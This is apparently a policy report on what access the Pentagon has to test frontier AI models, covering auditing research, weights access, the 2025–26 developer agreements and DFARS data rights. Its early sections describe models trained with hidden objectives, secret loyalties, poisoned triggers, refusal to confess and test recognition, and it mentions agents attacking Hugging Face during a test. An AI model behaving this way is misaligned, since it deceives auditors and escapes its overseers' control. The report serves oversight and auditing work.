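*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment on hidden aims. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing these flaws, one of which was that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents.

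Four teams, none of which knew about the objective, then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The successful teams used the training data, the model's behaviour and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can sometimes interpret. According to a summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), simply asking the model about its objective worked 0 per cent of the time under realistic conditions.

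This is evidence for deeper access, but it doesn't show that the weights made the difference. The three successful teams also had training data, and one team with an API is a small sample. Two experiments from 2026 help distinguish between these explanations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the list included a correct guess 35.5 per cent of the time.

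The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under test had to continue as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or altered the models' internals helped less. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the group of models where they helped most, and made almost no difference on some others. One, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

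Weights may still be useful to testers. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools, and a skilled person might do better. The black-box advantage also shrank on the models that were hardest to audit, and largely disappeared where the researchers had combined training on example conversations with the stronger training against confession. Not everyone with "API access" could use the best tool, because it needs raw text completion, which a chat window like GenAI.mil's doesn't allow.

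Lamerton and Roger tested a harder case. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of such conversations and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. Five standard black-box techniques detected nothing in any of the models, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique worked 17 per cent of the time.

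The secret was much easier to find in the training data. The researchers had an AI model read a random sample of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. It picked out harmful examples even when only about one in 32 conversations was harmful, although it raised more false alarms than when the proportion was higher.

Real training data would be harder to check. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a simpler trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. In a set of a million documents containing those 250, a random sample of 100 would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of them. Developers train frontier models on far more documents than that, so someone would have to screen all of the data. The examples in the experiment also openly encouraged violence, but a careful saboteur would choose text that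 looked harmless.

Inspecting internals is most promising for determining whether a model recognises tests, which neither outputs nor training data settle well. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in tests, even if it has not done so yet. Apollo had to rely on Astra's written remarks about tests, but a probe could also catch cases where the model recognised a test without writing that down.

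A probe doesn't show whether the model acts on the information, though. Probes can also give false alarms. In the sandbagging contest, they correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, but they also reacted to unusual behavior in the normal models. A positive result is therefore a poor basis for rejecting a model, although it is a good reason to investigate further.

To detect a hidden loyalty, the Department would gain most from the training data or a trustworthy account of how someone screened it. To find errors in summaries, it would gain most from its own documents and an ordinary API. The weights would help most with test recognition and with finding unusual inputs that make a model fail. Casper and colleagues explain that attacks that use a model's internals can search for such inputs much more efficiently.

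### Who holds, inspects, changes and publishes

"Access to the weights" can refer to several different rights, and an agreement can grant one without the others.

Custody of a model means holding a copy of it, which does not guarantee access to the weights. When a model runs on a classified network, the weights may sit on a server inside a government building. But staff may have only a chat window, the software may keep the weights encrypted, and the contract may forbid anyone to examine them. Government testers then have no more access to the model than if it had stayed in the developer's data centre.

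Custody can still help with testing if it stops the developer from replacing the model without notice. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need lasting access to a model version to repeat a test on it after a newer version comes out. After a bad strike, for instance, an investigator could rerun the version involved if the Department had the right to keep it.

Auditors can inspect a model's internals without holding a copy of its weights, for example through an interface Casper and colleagues describe that lets them run white-box tools on the developer's servers. A developer can also let customers modify a model without seeing its weights, as OpenAI has done by letting them fine-tune GPT-3.5, one of its older models, through an API. If only the developer may change a model, the Department can't use fine-tuning to test it and can't correct a fault itself.

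Permission to publish is separate from all of these rights. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, though it sees much less of the models than a developer. METR has seen private evidence at Anthropic but could not publish most of what it found most informative. A Pentagon tester with full access might likewise be unable to tell Congress, or even another military command, about a dangerous fault. Negotiators who ask only for a model on a government network would leave all these other rights unsettled.

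### Why developers keep their weights to themselves

The developers' most serious reason for withholding the weights is the risk of theft. The Zero Energy result shows what an Astra model could do for a thief who had removed its safeguards. Developers can't recall stolen weights, though they can change an API's credentials after a break-in.

Trade secrets are another concern, and they can leak even if the weights don't. Charnock and colleagues note that if an API returns the probability of each possible next word, evaluators can work out details such as the model's size. Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. Deeper access for evaluators also costs money, because the developer's engineers have to set up secure systems and supervise them.

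Casper and colleagues reply that inspection doesn't require handing over the weights. Besides the restricted interface, they suggest letting auditors develop tests on a mock version of the model, which the developer then runs on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts would cover what the auditors learn, as they do for financial auditors.

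Charnock and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets, because rival companies regularly recruit them. That is a fair answer on know-how but less convincing on theft, because auditors would add to the number of people with access. To limit the danger, the paper suggests accounts that expire automatically, access only to what a task requires, and a log of everything the auditors do. Common standards and a single contact person would reduce the cost.

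Some of these methods are not ready. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had worked out how to build an interface both flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers, because some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

An intelligence unit can't take secret reports to the developer's premises for supervised access, and the developer might learn what the military tests for. The Department could use invented material at the developer's office to look for hidden behaviour, and real reports on its own network to measure errors. If a classified server already holds a copy of the weights, cleared testers could inspect that copy there, which would be less risky than making another one.

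Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *AuditBench* offers some support for Google's preference, at least for behaviour that varied prompts can bring out, but in the secret loyalty experiment, testing inputs and outputs was not enough.

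### What open-weight models change

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for others to download. Subject to the licence, the Department could store a copy, inspect it, fine-tune it and keep the same version for years without negotiating each step. The AI chip maker NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and the American start-up Reflection AI set out to build frontier models with open weights.

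Much of the research on deeper access depends on open-weight models. Sheshadri and colleagues mainly used Meta's Llama, Taylor and colleagues built their sandbagging models from it, and Lamerton and Roger used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Government testers could also practise on open-weight models, so that they would know what to ask for when a developer of closed models offered them a week of access.

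A buyer can't learn from open weights what went into the training. Lamerton and Roger's audits failed on modified versions of openly downloadable models, and it was the training data that revealed the loyalty. NVIDIA has published a large part of the training data for some Nemotron models, which is more than most developers release. Reflection said in October 2025 that it would release its weights but keep most of its data and training methods private. A buyer could inspect such a model closely and still not know who chose its training examples, which tests it failed during development, or what the developer did about those failures.

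Open-weight models may also be less capable. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found in internal evaluations that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. It later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in cybersecurity ability.

Models with open weights can still be easy to break and prone to cheating. In Gray Swan's November contest, attackers broke NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, in 11.4 per cent of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra least often, in 0.3 per cent. InternetUA reports that open models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, although two closed models had the highest rates.

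An enemy can download an open-weight model too. It could search its own copy for inputs that make the model fail, then use them against the Department's copy. Closed weights reduce this danger but don't remove it, because some attacks developed on open models have also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fine-tuning might protect the Department's copy against some known attacks, but the changed model would need to be tested again.

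An open-weight model could be a sensible choice for routine work such as travel orders, where mistakes are easy to catch. If the Department used one to nominate targets, it would have to weigh the ability to inspect the model against weaker safeguards and possibly more errors. It would also need more people to inspect it than its responsible AI office had in early 2026.

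## What access the Pentagon's agreements grant

A prototype agreement comes with few standard clauses, so the Department's negotiators had to ask for each kind of access separately. In the published terms, all four companies agree to give briefings, but none agrees to open its weights or training records to inspection or to hand over its complete test results. The government has blacked out much of the text, so the agreements may grant more access than the public can see.

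### The released documents

The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, along with later amendments, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit, has posted the documents online. Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, covers deployment on classified networks. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the other companies' equivalent contracts.

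The amendments added new deliverables, the items a contract obliges the seller to hand over. The government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The redactions are unfortunate because a duty to hand over test results would most naturally appear in a list of deliverables.

The table below covers the 2025 agreements and their amendments up to February 2026. It is based on the terms The Intercept has quoted and on the companies' statements. "Redacted" means the government has blacked out a passage whose heading covers the subject. "Unknown" means neither the quoted terms nor the statements settle the point.

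| Access | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings on model performance | Granted | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Weights | Unknown | Unknown | Refused | Unknown |
| Training details | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evaluation results | Redacted | Unknown | Partly granted | Unknown |
| Incident reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The only refusal comes from an Anthropic official, who told DefenseScoop soon after the July 2025 awards that "we do not share our model weights". This was a statement of company policy, and the contract terms may differ. It also doesn't establish who held copies of the weights. When Anthropic announced its award, it said that its Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, ran on Amazon's cloud infrastructure, and that Claude was part of Palantir's work on classified networks. Copies could therefore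 have been on computers that Anthropic did not own without anyone in government having the right to open them. Soldiers who used Claude through Palantir's software may also have done so under a separate contract with its own access terms.

Anthropic's "partly granted" is based on the same announcement's promise to exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback". Performance data seems closer to a test result than a briefing does, but the phrase could cover figures on speed and cost. Because this is an exchange, some of the data may also go from the Department to the company.

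In April 2026, while fighting the supply chain designation in court, Anthropic also said that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test its models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). How much the Pentagon could learn from such testing would depend on how long it had and whether Anthropic would switch off the safeguards. The question was partly historical by then, because the Pentagon had cancelled the company's $200 million agreement, as AM 920 The Answer's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* recounts.

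The row on incidents is empty for all four companies, and incidents can happen at the developer or in the military. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and none of the terms quoted so far would have obliged OpenAI to tell the Pentagon. Other failures happen on military networks, where the developer can't see them. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. A useful term on incidents would have to require each party to report to the other.

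### What the companies agreed to do

The companies' main task is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Before that, they help officials find jobs in which a model might be worth trying. Anthropic said it would fine-tune its prototypes on the Department's data. Under that arrangement, the company changes the model, and government testers would need separate permission to change it themselves.

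The agreements also provide for policy exercises. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, and Google leads seminars on "responsible AI". Officials who attend may ask developers better questions afterwards, but these sessions are general education and don't teach them how often Gemini misreads an intelligence report.

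Under the heading of information sharing, the companies give the Department access to their best language models, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and brief it on "frontier AI model performance". Google also briefs it on how adversaries use AI. Some of these meetings are classified.

The Department may also give the companies briefings on its missions and threats, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", which are sets of test questions drawn from military work. Sharing these makes sense because a developer can't measure how its model handles after-action reports if the developer has never seen one, and it can run a large test faster than a small government office can. The drawback is that the questions may end up in a model's training data, even by accident. The Department could guard against this problem by withholding a second set of questions and scoring the model on them itself.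 Whether it does so is not public.

The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what could go wrong with future AI. The contracts credit them with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects to companies judging their own risks, considers that description dubious. The stated purpose is to understand risks from "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features". This could help an office with 30 days to deploy each new model, because it could start designing tests before the model arrived. The commitment does not require the company to report on the model that soldiers are already using.

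### Whether a briefing is a test result

A briefing can include test results, but the quoted wording doesn't require them. One passage calls for the companies to brief the Department on model performance, case studies of AI applications, "or projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Read literally, the "or" lets a company meet the obligation by presenting only projections. A second passage, on technical exchange meetings, is a little firmer because it lists model performance "and" case studies. Neither passage specifies which model version or tests the companies must cover, or in how much detail.

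Those details determine how far a figure can be trusted. Suppose a developer tells the intelligence unit that its model got an important detail wrong in 2 per cent of summaries. If that means 1 error in 50 summaries, the true rate could be as high as 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it means 100 errors in 5,000, the upper limit is about 2.4 per cent. The developer's slide would show 2 per cent in both cases. The unit would also want to see the errors, since a misspelt name and an invented missile battery may count equally towards the 2 per cent.

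A sentence or two in a contract could require the developer to deliver, with each new version, the results of every safety test it ran on that version, including the number of trials and a record of each failure. Officials could then file the results, recheck them and compare them with those for the next version.

Unlike documents, briefings let the audience ask questions. A developer may also be franker in private, so Pentagon officials with clearances might get the kind of candour that METR got in Anthropic's private risk report. But the developer decides how candid to be, and officials won't ask about a test they don't know exists.

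### OpenAI's terms of February 2026

When OpenAI announced its first Pentagon agreement in June 2025, it said every use had to comply with its usage policies. On 27 February 2026 it signed an amendment that extended the work to classified networks and allowed "all lawful purposes", with some limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that within days OpenAI was amending the deal, which Altman had described as "opportunistic and sloppy".

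OpenAI has published parts of the agreement and an explanation of them, but not the full contract. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets. OpenAI published the fullest account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on 28 February and added language on domestic surveillance on 2 March. OpenAI wrote it to reassure readers about how the military would use its models, so it contains little on how the military would check them. Even so, three of the published terms affect testing.

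First, the deployment is cloud-only, so OpenAI does not put its models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI does not explain where the weights are stored or whether government staff may examine them. A general right for the Department to modify the weights would be hard to reconcile with the control OpenAI says it keeps, but a right to inspect them would be compatible with it.

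Second, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of training and software that restrict what a model does. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI runs and can update. An update could make the Department's earlier tests out of date, and OpenAI does not promise in the published passages to warn the Department first.

OpenAI also says that it is not providing models with "guardrails off". Guardrails make sense for a product that thousands of people will use, but they make testing harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off. If OpenAI's statement covers testing as well as deployment, this agreement gives the Pentagon less access than the institute has had. But the statement may cover only deployment, and the Pentagon may have arranged such tests elsewhere.

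Third, OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and the amendment allows the company to send them to combatant commands, which direct military operations in a region or field. OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop". Cleared staff make OpenAI more likely to hear about failures on classified networks. They can also explain the model's odd behaviour to the Department, although they work for the company that developed it.

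The only published clause about testing cites the Department's directive on autonomous weapons and requires that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deployment. The clause doesn't specify who runs the tests or what OpenAI must supply for them. It may also not apply to a model that summarises reports and suggests targets to an officer, since such a model might not count as part of a weapon system.

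In the March update, OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The restriction is meant to prevent surveillance. But the NSA is one of the few government bodies known to have compared language models for security, and the published wording leaves unclear whether testing a model counts as using it.

OpenAI says this architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published terms give the Department no matching right to verify OpenAI's claims about the model.

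Such a right may exist in the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted in full. The heading could refer to the Department supervising the model, to OpenAI monitoring the Department, or to both parties reporting incidents. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for xAI and Google. However, OpenAI's section appears in its classified-network amendment, and the government had not yet released the other companies' classified-network contracts, so the absence doesn't show that those companies face less oversight.

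The Department objected to Anthropic's influence over military systems, and Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" for models in classified settings. The Department then gave a contract to OpenAI, which openly keeps control of its safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* asks why the administration accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic, even though OpenAI has stronger means of enforcing them. It credits OpenAI for publishing more terms in March and asks for further detail.

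### What a use restriction can reveal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was mainly about who decides how the military uses a model, but it also revealed some safety evidence. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, argues that Claude should not be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and says the company "has never tested Claude for those uses". Anthropic had no confidence that the model would work reliably or safely in support of autonomous warfare.

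Anthropic was suing the government when it wrote this and had a strong incentive to present its restrictions as technical caution. Still, a company gains little by inventing a gap in its own testing. The Department could use the restrictions to tell roughly which uses the developer's evidence did not cover. It cannot tell this from an "all lawful uses" clause, because the law permits many uses that no developer has tested.

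The Department can reasonably answer that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. It could keep to that principle and still ask every developer to list the military uses the developer has tested, the uses it hasn't, and the results. The Department could then see which tests it had to run itself, and the list wouldn't restrict anyone.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

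The disputed phrase appears in a deliverable called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The released text defines mission models as ones "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". The government did not indicate which requests those refusal rates would apply to.

The Intercept had good grounds for treating the document as final. Its FOIA request covered executed contracts and excluded drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the text with the phrase was the signed version.

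Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft, offered to explain how it came to be released, and then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

In a categorical denial, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Department had proposed the language, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the executed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon's denial was narrower. Its spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which would be true even if a later contract had replaced an earlier one that included it.

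The denials could well be correct. The signature and the disputed text are in separate documents, so OpenAI may have signed a different version of P00003, and agencies sometimes release the wrong file. The lawyer's first answer and the lack of a draft marking are evidence against the denials. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) still treated the wording as disputed on 13 September, and no corrected version seems to have come out by early December. Either way, OpenAI says the Department asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

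The classified-network amendment of 27 February has the same heading about testing mission models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. The government has already released an earlier definition, so it is hard to see what secret the final one would reveal. The rest of the passage matters more for judging safety, because it may specify who tests the mission models, on what tasks, and whether the Department receives the results or only the refined model.

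### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Department announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. DW counted seven: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, counted eight, including Oracle. SpaceX was on the list because it had merged with xAI.

The Department described the agreements' purpose in broad terms, such as helping troops make decisions in complex operations. It did not immediately answer a question about financial terms, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which AI products the agreements covered. NVIDIA's agreement, for example, could cover its development tools as well as its models.

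That uncertainty affects what access the Department has. If the Department is using one of NVIDIA's open-weight models, it can download and inspect the weights regardless of the contract's terms. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that host other companies' models, and an agreement with the host may not entitle the Department to the developer's test results. Reflection had not publicly released a model when the Department chose the company, so there was no public system card or outside test to consult. Any evidence about the model's safety must have come from Reflection or from tests the government has not disclosed.

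In a letter dated 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements and any changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, whether the Department had offered any of the eight companies a concession it had refused Anthropic, and what criteria Reflection had met. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

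Most of the ten questions concern surveillance, autonomous weapons and how the Department chose its suppliers. None directly concerns what the companies must disclose about their models, though the full contracts would show it. A narrower request, with four yes-or-no questions about each company, might be easier to grant in public: whether the Department may inspect the weights, see the training records, receive complete test results and learn of serious incidents. The answers would reveal very little about military operations.

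## Data rights and commercial purchasing rules

Under purchasing law, the list of deliverables determines what a developer must give the Pentagon. Data rights, the government's licence to use, change or share technical data and software, separately determine what the government may do with what it receives.

Negotiators can secure broad rights to use a model's weights but neglect to require their delivery, or the reverse. If a contract let the government copy and change the weights for any purpose but did not list them as a deliverable, the Department would have a licence to a file it had never received. Alternatively, the government could have the weights on its own server under a licence that only lets staff run the model. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) therefore tells buyers to match every deliverable with a licence. It adds that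 the company normally remains the owner, even when the government gets the broadest licence available.

### The standard licences

The rules for ordinary contracts are in part 227 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department of Defense's addition to the government-wide purchasing rules. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have used a rewritten version, the Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. A class deviation is a memo directing officials to use new text in place of the published regulation.

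The rewrite renumbered the main clauses. Clauses 252.227-7013 (noncommercial data) and 252.227-7014 (noncommercial software) became a single clause, 252.227-7989, and clause 252.227-7015 (data about commercial products) became 252.227-7990. Older guides and rules, such as the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), use the old numbers. The notice for a webinar on the changes, *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, describes them mainly as consolidation and plainer language, and the standard licences remain the same.

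The Department planned to propose formal rules for public comment in fiscal year 2026, according to Redstone GCI's *DoD Issues FAR and DFARS Revolutionary Overhaul Class Deviations*. The law firm Wiley's tracker, *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul*, still described the new text as class deviations in September 2026. One procedure in the text refers officials to a clause with a placeholder number, "252.227-YYYY".

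| Licence | What the government may do | When it usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Use, change and share the item for any purpose, and let others do so | The government paid for all the development |
| Government purpose rights | Anything inside government, but share it outside only for government purposes | The government and the company both paid |
| Limited rights | Use and change technical data inside government, and share it outside only in a few cases | The company paid for everything |
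| Restricted rights | Run noncommercial software on one computer at a time, back it up and change it | The company paid for everything |
| Commercial licence | Whatever the seller's licence allows | The company sells the software to the public |

Except for commercial software, the government's licence depends mostly on who paid for development. Officials apply this test to the smallest practicable part of a product, such as a single subroutine, so one product can come under several licences. Government purpose rights normally last five years and then become unlimited rights, though the parties can agree on a different period.

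Even under a licence that grants only limited or restricted rights, the Department may show an item to a "covered Government support contractor", a firm it hires for independent advice on a programme. The firm must have no affiliation with the seller or its direct competitors. The seller can demand a nondisclosure agreement but can't veto the disclosure. An independent evaluator working for the Pentagon might therefore be able to study a developer's private test records, if the developer had delivered them under such a licence.

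### Why a frontier model comes on the seller's terms

DFARS defines commercial software broadly. The definition covers software that a company has sold, licensed or offered to the public, and software that needs only a minor modification to meet the contract's requirements. The models the Pentagon buys from OpenAI, Google and xAI are closely related to products that anyone can use, so they will usually fit the definition.

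Pentagon officials must buy commercial software under the licence the public normally gets, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or does not meet users' needs. They may not require the seller to provide technical information that it does not normally give the public, except information documenting changes the government paid for. They can ask for more and offer to pay for it, but the seller can refuse.

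The public normally gets access to a frontier model through an API or a chat window, along with some instructions and a system card. By default, then, the Department gets roughly what any other large customer gets. The usual licence can also forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software or attack its safeguards. Red teams need to attack safeguards, so these terms may hinder testing.

The rules give the Department broader data rights for other commercial products. If it buys a commercial engine, it can require the data needed to operate and maintain the engine when the data ordinary customers receive "is not sufficient for military purposes". The rule for commercial software has no such exception. That makes some sense for a word processor, which does the same job for military and civilian users, but less for a model that will read reports an enemy may have planted.

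### What a prototype agreement changes

The 2025 awards were prototype agreements under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, so none of these rules automatically restricted or protected the Department.

When negotiating a prototype agreement, officials may require a company to give up rights in privately developed software as a condition of winning, which they may not do in an ordinary contract. The Department could therefore have told all four developers in 2025 that it would sign only with companies that opened their weights to inspection. However, an ordinary contract for noncommercial software includes a standard clause that gives the government rights in whatever it pays to develop, while a prototype agreement has such a clause only if the negotiators write one.

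They do have guidance on what to ask for. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* notes that the Department's manual on ordering data from contractors, DoDM 5010.12, covers these agreements as well as ordinary contracts.

Section 4022 lets the Department award follow-on production without a new competition if it held one for the prototype and the company completed the prototype successfully. This saves time and rewards a company whose product works, but it weakens the Department's bargaining position.

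If switching to a rival's model would cost the Department $30 million in new software, training and delay, the current developer could raise its price by almost that much, or refuse access that the Department values at almost that much, and still offer the better deal. Refusing access would have been riskier for the developer at the prototype stage, when the Department had no switching costs and three other companies wanted the work.

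If the production award is an ordinary contract, the DFARS restrictions also apply again. Officials who did not ask for training records in the prototype agreement may then be unable to require them. One solution is a priced option, which lets the Department buy specified data or rights later at a price agreed at the start. The Department's guidebook says special terms are easiest to negotiate early in a product's life, when competition is more likely.

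The Department still has some leverage at the production stage. It can decline to place the order or hold another competition, and having several models on GenAI.mil makes either threat more credible. Its move off Anthropic's models in 2026 shows that it can switch, but also that switching can take half a year.

### One model in four layers

Suppose a developer trains a model with its own money, and the Pentagon then pays it to fine-tune the model on thousands of military reports so that an intelligence unit can use it for summaries. The table shows what the Pentagon would probably get from an ordinary contract written without AI safety in mind, and which term would improve each result.

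| Layer | Likely default | Term that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The seller's usual licence, with no delivery | An access agreement that lets government testers inspect each version in use |
| Fine-tuned version | Disputed: the usual licence, or government purpose rights if it no longer counts as commercial | A line that lists the new weights as a deliverable and states the government's rights in them |
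| Test results | The system card, plus any results the contract requires | An order for named tests on each version, with the results as a deliverable |
| Training records | None for the base model; perhaps some for the fine-tuning | An access agreement for the base model's records, and a deferred ordering clause for the rest |

In a prototype agreement, the middle column would be emptier still, because the Department would have only what the parties had written down.

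The guidance that accompanies part 227 suggests access agreements when delivery is too expensive or not feasible. Under such an agreement, officials can view, copy or modify material that stays in the company's facility or online system. The guidance mentions cloud and subscription products, so such an agreement suits a developer that will not hand over its base weights but might allow supervised inspection.

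The guidance also mentions escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy until an agreed event occurs. The event might be the developer's bankruptcy, or an investigation that requires the exact version involved in a strike. However, escrow gives the Department nothing to test before then and creates another copy that someone could steal.

The DFARS definitions also do not mention weights, so it is unclear how to classify them. Computer software includes programs, algorithms and formulae but excludes databases, and a file of weights somewhat resembles both. If weights are commercial software, the seller's licence governs what the Department may do with a copy. If they are technical data about a commercial product, the standard terms let the Department use and modify a delivered copy inside government. A contract that names the weights and states the rights in them avoids a dispute over which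 rules apply.

Paying for a model to be fine-tuned may not give the Pentagon broad rights to the result. The DFARS definition of a minor modification includes changes "of the type customarily provided in the commercial marketplace", and developers already sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers. A developer could therefore argue that the fine-tuned model is still commercial software and comes under its usual licence.

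If that argument failed, the version would be noncommercial software that both sides had paid for. The government would get government purpose rights for five years and unlimited rights after that. A developer would be unlikely to accept this, because fine-tuned weights contain almost everything that makes the base weights valuable, so it would insist on a special licence before starting work.

Some kinds of fine-tuning leave the base model's weights unchanged and produce a small additional file, an adapter. If the Department paid for all of the adapter's development, it could claim unlimited rights in it. But an adapter doesn't work without the base model, so the Department couldn't move its summarising tool to another company's servers without the developer's consent.

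The standard rules are most helpful for test results. Clause 252.227-7989 gives the government unlimited rights in test data if the contract specified the testing as part of the work. The Department could give the results to another command, a congressional committee or an outside evaluator without the developer's permission, subject to the usual secrecy rules. Data from tests the developer ran earlier for its own purposes doesn't qualify.

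The contract must also define an acceptable report. For the intelligence unit, the report could have to include the number of trials, the exact model version and a record of every failure. If a company delivers technical data late or incomplete, another standard clause lets the Department withhold up to 10 per cent of the contract price. On a $200 million contract, that would be up to $20 million, enough to give the company a strong incentive to finish the report.

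**Training records.** Clause 252.227-7995, on deferred ordering, lets the Department order technical data that the company generated under the contract but did not originally have to deliver. The Department can do so until three years after it accepts the last of the other items or the contract ends. It pays only for converting, copying and delivering the data. This helps with safety because officials often learn which log they need only after something goes wrong. The clause does not state how long the developer must keep its logs, so a careful drafter would add a retention period to the contract.

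Deferred ordering covers the fine-tuning records but not the base model's records, which the developer created before the contract existed. If an error like Google's misapplied penalty happened during base training, it would be in the records that are hardest to get, and the Department would have to negotiate access to them separately.

### The C-17 and other aircraft

The Department has had problems before because it left questions about data rights until later. In July 2006, GAO found that the Army and the Air Force lacked technical data rights they needed to support several weapon systems, including the C-17, F-22 and C-130J aircraft. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Roland Trope's 2026 article for lawyers who advise AI companies, quotes the findings at length.

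The Air Force wanted government depots to be able to maintain the C-17 so that it could support the aircraft in a national emergency. But it lacked the rights to the necessary data, and some suppliers declined to provide that data. Across the programmes GAO examined, the services had to change their plans for depot maintenance, new sources of supply or competitive bidding on spare parts.

GAO concluded that the main cause was decisions officials had made when they first bought the systems. The Department's policy did not require programme managers to work out their long-term data needs. The Department had also not acted on GAO's earlier recommendation to put more emphasis on data rights. GAO warned that the government has the most leverage early in a purchase.

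According to the guidebook, Department officials once sought rights to all technical data, then assumed they needed little or none for commercial products, and now aim for terms tailored to each programme. The guidebook is advisory, and *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* notes that it creates no new law or regulation.

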